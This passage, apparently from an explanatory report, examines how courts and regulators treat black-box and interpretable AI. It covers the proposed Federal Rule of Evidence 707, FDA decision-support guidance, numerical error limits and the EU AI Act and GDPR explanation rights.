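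Under *Daubert*, a judge has to decide whether a method is reliable and whether it was reliably applied to the case. A model can be tested on held-out data without anyone looking inside it, so Garrett and Rudin go too far when they write that nobody can assess whether AI has real benefits without first being able to interpret it. The argument for interpretability is much stronger on the second question. A test on thousands of samples may not show whether the defendant's sample resembles them, and someone who can follow the calculation can better judge that.

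The shift in the burden of proof is probably the most important part of the proposal. In *Wakefield*, the defence had to justify examining the program's workings, whereas Garrett and Rudin's rule would require the prosecution, which has much better access to the evidence, to justify keeping them hidden. The prosecution could, for example, compare the black-box program with the best interpretable one on the same DNA mixtures and report a confidence interval for the difference in errors.

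#### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure would destroy the value of their software, and the judges in *Foley* accepted this. But a judge can order a company to let one defence expert read the code under a protective order without giving the program away, as the New Jersey court did. Police and courts are also the main customers, so they could require disclosure in their contracts. Garrett and Rudin suspect that some of these programs would prove not worth buying if people could see how they work.

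A protective order doesn't satisfy their own standard, however. It gives one expert access, while jurors and the defendant still can't follow the model.

#### Tools without an interpretable equal

The proposal assumes that a glass box usually performs as well as a black box. Garrett and Rudin claim that black boxes do "predictably worse" in settings like the criminal system, but comparisons on rearrest records mostly find that the two perform equally well. That is still enough to justify interpretable risk scores for bail and parole.

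Facial recognition is a harder case, since the accurate systems are deep neural networks and no point score can compare faces. The presumption would allow such a system if the government proved both its advantage and that it works on the kind of picture in evidence. DNA software is in between. Its statistical principles are public, but it tries a very large number of possible explanations for a mixture, and few jurors could follow the calculation even if the company published everything. A requirement that jurors "fully understand" a program would, if read literally, exclude many programs that specialists understand well.

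#### Disclosure without understanding

Source code may not help a defendant much. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of it, and Perlin has estimated that reviewing them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years of full-time work. Source code helps even less with a neural network, because the code may be short while the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

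Perlin's estimate assumes that an expert must read every line at the same slow pace. The expert who examined New York City's tool looked at the parts that mattered, ran the program, and found the discarded data without spending years on it. For many defendants, a working copy that an expert could rerun with different inputs would be more useful than a printout of the code.

### Proposed Rule 707

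Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it covers software when an expert relies on it, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. For example, a police officer who doesn't know how facial recognition works could run a search and tell the jury that the computer picked out the defendant. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

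In August 2025 the federal rulemakers published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. It would have exempted simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservations, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice influenced the draft, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

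Others thought Rule 707 was unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules already deal with complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice told the committee that it would rather have no such rule, since parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example involving generative AI.

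Federal public defenders disagreed. Nicole Owens, who heads the defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that they were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that only copies a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, and AI that searches the copy for patterns and infers the owner's main contacts. Both accounts can be true because most federal prosecutions end in guilty pleas, so evidence can affect many cases without a judge writing an opinion about it.

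#### The redraft of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action on Rule 707 and to study a new draft instead. The new draft covers the products of "artificial intelligence" rather than "machine-generated" evidence, and it requires advance notice to the other side. It drops the exception for simple instruments but exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

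The committee considered three versions. The strictest required an expert both to establish reliability before the judge and to testify at trial. Another required an expert only for the judge's decision. Members preferred the third, in which the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though a judge could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

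The draft's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would seem to include a ten-line point score running on a computer. But an expert could explain the point score to a judge in a few minutes, so an interpretable model would have a practical advantage even though the draft doesn't require one.

#### Should validation tests be enough?

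Some commenters wanted an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could prove reliability without one, and the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, expected this to become more likely as the technology improved. The draft's explanatory note says the standards are ordinarily impossible to meet without an expert, but it allows for "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

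Under the note, if nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, a judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been proved. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by showing, through evidence such as validation studies, that its error rate is low. A black box with a proven low error rate could therefore still reach a jury. Garrett and Rudin's rule is much stricter because it would require a reason for using a black box at all, however well it performed.

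A low error rate on its own can mislead a court. Suppose a large test has shown that a facial recognition system wrongly matches photographs of two different people once in every million comparisons. If police compare a picture of an unknown robber with ten million driving-licence photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. If the robber has no licence, every match is false. The error rate is correct, but a juror who hears "one in a million" may think that the defendant is almost certainly the robber.

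Somebody therefore has to explain which error the test measured and whether the test resembled the case. The draft note asks judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side can get access, for example through a research licence. A written study could answer some of these questions, but nobody can cross-examine a study about a blurred photograph that it didn't include, so the case for requiring an expert is strong even when the validation is excellent. The expert needs to understand the test and its limits, and seeing inside the model helps with that but isn't always necessary.

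Bellin proposes instead to treat an AI system's statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would apply the same rule to a computer's output, with exceptions for trustworthy statements. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with software. Bellin's approach would keep out the officer's account of ChatGPT's opinion, but it may not deal well with a validated DNA program, since hearsay law has no test for error rates.

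#### The autumn meeting

The committee took up its AI proposals again in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she didn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI-made images in the future. The committee met partly to evaluate whether either rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

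Rule 707 looks unlikely to take effect. Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the version published in 2025. The redraft may also fail, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The article attributes this to concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. If the committee does revive the rule, it would first have to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, judges who face AI evidence without an expert will have to decide for themselves how much proof of reliability to demand.

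## What do medical regulators and the EU AI Act require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before sale, mainly on evidence of how well it performs. Some decision-support software does not need this review if, among other conditions, a doctor can check the basis of each recommendation. The European Union's AI Act will add requirements for accuracy, transparency and human oversight, starting in December 2027 for court and police software and in August 2028 for medical devices. Neither the FDA nor the EU bans black-box models from medicine or sets a general maximum error rate.

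### Two routes in US law

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or guides its treatment is normally a medical device. The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. For a Class III device, the riskiest kind, a company usually needs approval and has to show directly that the device is safe and effective. Most Class II devices need only clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the FDA has put such software in Class II, with rules for future products of the same kind.

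A company can support its application with anything from a test on stored images to a trial like IDx-DR's. It doesn't have to show that anyone can follow the model's calculation. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA considers its 2025 draft recommendations for AI devices most relevant to deep learning and neural networks. The FDA therefore expects companies to submit black boxes.

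The second route avoids FDA review altogether. In 2016 Congress decided that some decision-support software is not a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
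3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA illustrates these conditions with dozens of examples, including the following.

| What the software does | Does the FDA treat it as a device? | Main reason |
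|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows which guideline criteria the patient meets | No | The doctor can check the guideline |
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | The decision isn't urgent |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Sounds an alarm when a patient's record suggests sepsis | Yes | The decision is urgent |
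| Uses a scoring algorithm to advise on drug treatment for a suspected stroke | Yes | The decision is urgent |
| Finds abnormalities in a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |

Making the models interpretable wouldn't change the last four results. A doctor might easily follow the stroke algorithm, but it is still a device because the doctor has no time to review it. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alarm like Epic's would be a device even if Epic replaced its model with a published point score.

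The current FDA guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and makes a small correction to the January 6 version, which replaced the 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that weren't in the law. That version treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA now tolerates some of these scores, along with other software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can argue for a different reading of the law.

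### How the exemption rewards interpretability

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how it works, what data they used to build it and how it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected values. The FDA wants this information "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", and it lists AI among the acceptable methods, so a black-box model can qualify.

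In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's findings and the rest of the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence. The FDA still treats the software as a device, because the developer hasn't disclosed exactly which facts the software uses, or enough about whether the validation data were independent and representative, and because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

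A point score would meet the first and third of these requirements almost automatically, because the list of points shows the inputs and their influence. The developer of a black-box model has to produce an explanation and may have to test whether doctors understand it. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to choose an interpretable model, because it takes less work to qualify and avoid an FDA application.

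But it gives them nearly as good a reason to add a post hoc explanation. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* (2023) cites the fourth condition as one reason developers increasingly accept that doctors should be able to review "some form of explanation". The FDA doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model. A company could use SHAP to list the variables that influenced a recommendation, and a language model could write reasons for its diagnosis and cite a guideline. A doctor can check whether the guideline supports the diagnosis, but not whether the model reached the diagnosis for the reasons it gave.

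The exemption also doesn't depend on a tool's error rate. A point score for long-term heart risk could miss 40% of the patients who later have heart attacks and still reach doctors without FDA review. The developer should disclose the validation results, but the guidance sets no minimum. A black box that missed 5% would need FDA review if its developer couldn't explain its recommendations. In effect, the doctor's review substitutes for the FDA's. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and uses it to justify excluding urgent decisions from the exemption. The apartment-price experiments, in which people who saw a model's weights were no better at correcting its mistakes, suggest that time to review a recommendation may not be enough.

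### What the FDA asks about uncertainty

The most detailed recommendations for software that is a medical device are in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft published for comment in January 2025. According to a guide by the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, the draft recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, breaking down results by characteristics such as age and sex, and keeping training and test data independent. It also recommends that the product's labelling describe its validation data, performance and known limitations, according to Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

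These requests cover much of what a hospital needs to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, but results for separate groups need far more cases. To show that a device misses at most 10% of ill patients, a developer needs to test it on 29 ill patients without a miss. To show this for each of five groups, with at most a 5% chance of any wrong result, the developer can allow only a 1% chance per group. That takes 44 ill patients in each group, or 220 in all, again without a miss. A developer who reports five group results from a much smaller test may satisfy a request for subgroup figures without showing that the device is safe for each group.

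The draft also proposes monitoring after release. PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice describes a monitoring plan as a way for companies to reduce risk. Monitoring matters even if neither the model nor the disease changes, because the mix of cases can differ between clinics. In the breast-imaging example from Humpherys and Jones, probabilities of 70% for "probably benign" and 30% for category 4A gave a 2.5% risk of cancer. Suppose the developer built the model where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10. At a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the correct probabilities for the same image are 28% and 72%, and the risk is 4.6%, but the model would still report 70% and 30%. A clinic could detect the problem by comparing the model's average probabilities with how often each category occurs.

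Humpherys and Jones want developers to state what each output means and to check that every later step, such as an insurer's coverage rule, preserves information about the patient's risk. This would be a useful addition to the FDA's requests, because a confidence interval for how often the label is right can't show whether the label leaves out a dangerous condition.

#### Planned updates

Retraining can fix a model that has gone out of date, but it creates a different model, so the old test no longer applies. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that a company can use a *predetermined change control plan* to describe in advance what it will change and how it will assess each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on writing these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change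 Control Plan* (2025).

Such a plan would be a good place for an error guarantee, as long as it counts every update as another attempt to pass. With ten updates and a 10% error limit, each update would need 51 error-free cases instead of 29.

#### Unfinished guidance

An FDA agenda places the final AI-device guidance on its "B-list" of topics the agency will complete if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, and describes this as part of a significant change of approach.

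The FDA (2026) is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Its discussion paper rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure. These criteria are also sensible for deciding where to require an error limit. Software that sends patients home without a doctor's review would rate high on both, while a tool that suggests extra diagnoses to a doctor would usually rate low on independence.

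### Does any regulator set a numerical error limit?

The FDA requires an error-probability guarantee for some products. One of its regulations covers continuous glucose monitors that can send readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the company must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the patient's true blood glucose, which is a guarantee with α = 15% and δ = 5%. If a company had 1,000 independent readings in this range, about 130 could be off by more than 15 mg/dL and the monitor would still pass. More than 98% of readings below 70 mg/dL must also be within 40 mg/dL of the true value.

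A laboratory can check a glucose monitor's reading within minutes, so a common limit is much easier to set for these monitors than for sepsis predictions. But the regulation shows that a numerical limit with a stated failure probability is compatible with US device law. IDx-DR's trial had limits of the same form, although they were goals for one product rather than a rule for every retinal camera system.

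Neither the FDA's decision-support guidance nor the AI Act mentions conformal prediction. A company could still submit a conformal guarantee as part of its evidence, and Humpherys and Jones note that the FDA has a research programme on measuring AI's uncertainty. The standard guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and patients, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for more. A test of the finished software on new patients, with results for the groups most at risk, would be easier to judge and could be used with any method.

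### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, a group that includes much diagnostic software. An annex lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, software that helps judges research facts and apply the law, and software that police use to assess evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.

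Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about criminal activity. The ban depends on the evidence behind a prediction, so it could cover a three-line rule as easily as a neural network.

For high-risk systems, the duties most relevant to errors and black boxes are these:

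- **Accuracy.** A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. The developer must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose.
- **Transparency.** The hospital or court using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe its limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
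- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and overrule or stop it.

The testing duty comes closest to an error limit. A developer has to choose the threshold before the test, as in a valid guarantee, but the Act doesn't cap the threshold or specify an acceptable failure probability. One company could set a 5% limit on missed sepsis cases and another 30%, and each would have to persuade an assessor that its choice was appropriate. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that technical standards will set out how developers can comply. These standards may later narrow the choice of threshold.

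None of these duties bans black-box models. A developer could probably meet the transparency duty with clear instructions, calibrated probabilities and a warning about cases the system handles badly, because a doctor can interpret "8% risk of sepsis" without knowing how the software calculated it.

#### When the duties start

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in the annex, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, including those in courts and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for products such as medical devices. The official reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In the meantime, the EU's existing medical-device law applies, which requires evidence of clinical performance.

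A company that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. So a court could start using a risk tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. This spares developers from having to redesign existing products, but it could also discourage them from updating an old model that has become less accurate.

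Medical devices may never face all of the AI Act's duties, because the EU's amendment lets the European Commission limit those on testing, accuracy, transparency and oversight where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027.

#### The right to an explanation

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The hospital, court or other user must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. Unlike most data-protection rules on automated decisions, this right applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI scan reader generally can't invoke it.

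Under this right, a prisoner could probably learn that a risk score contributed to a decision and what the other main reasons were. It is less clear whether the prisoner could learn how many points an old fight had added to the score. The right's starting date is also unclear. The 2026 postponement doesn't mention the right, which suggests that the right has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

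### Data protection and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, under a law that permits them, or where a contract requires them. The person can usually demand a human review and contest the result. The rules are tighter for decisions that use health data.

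Most decision support seems to fall outside this rule because a doctor or official makes the final decision. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a medical score that staff almost always follow, even if one of them formally makes the decision.

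People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that this right entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

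This ruling allows black boxes but restricts how organisations explain them. An insurer that automatically refuses to cover a scan could rerun its model and tell the patient that a different blood-pressure reading would have led to approval, which can be exactly true even if the model is a neural network. An explanation taken from a simpler model that imitates the insurer's might not describe how the insurer made its decision. A short point score would satisfy the ruling most easily.

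The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This gives people a stronger right than Eric Loomis had in Wisconsin. But it wouldn't help most European defendants and prisoners, because a separate directive governs data processing by police and criminal justice authorities. That directive also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't include the logic behind them.

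### What Rudin's proposals would add

Rudin's first proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable model performed equally well. None of these laws requires that comparison. For clearance, the FDA compares a new device with one already on the market, which may also be a black box. The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy but doesn't require anyone to check whether an interpretable model could achieve it. The proposal would therefore have the most effect on risk scores based on a few dozen facts, such as those for rearrest, because interpretable models are usually about as accurate there. It would rarely affect software that reads scans.

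The second proposal, that developers report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative, would require little change to the existing rules. The FDA's draft already recommends performance figures in a product's labelling, and the AI Act will require them in the instructions. A developer would add the same figures for an interpretable model trained on the same data and tested on the same patients. The main danger is that a company selling a black box has no reason to build a good competitor to it. Regulators could reduce this danger by having an independent group build the alternative, or by publishing the method that developers must use.

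Neither proposal would limit errors. If the best interpretable model and the best black box both missed 30% of sepsis cases, the first proposal would only require the hospital to use the interpretable one, and the second would only require the developer to report both miss rates. A rule like the one for glucose monitors would bar both models if their miss rates were above the limit, but it would not give a patient or prisoner an explanation of a decision.
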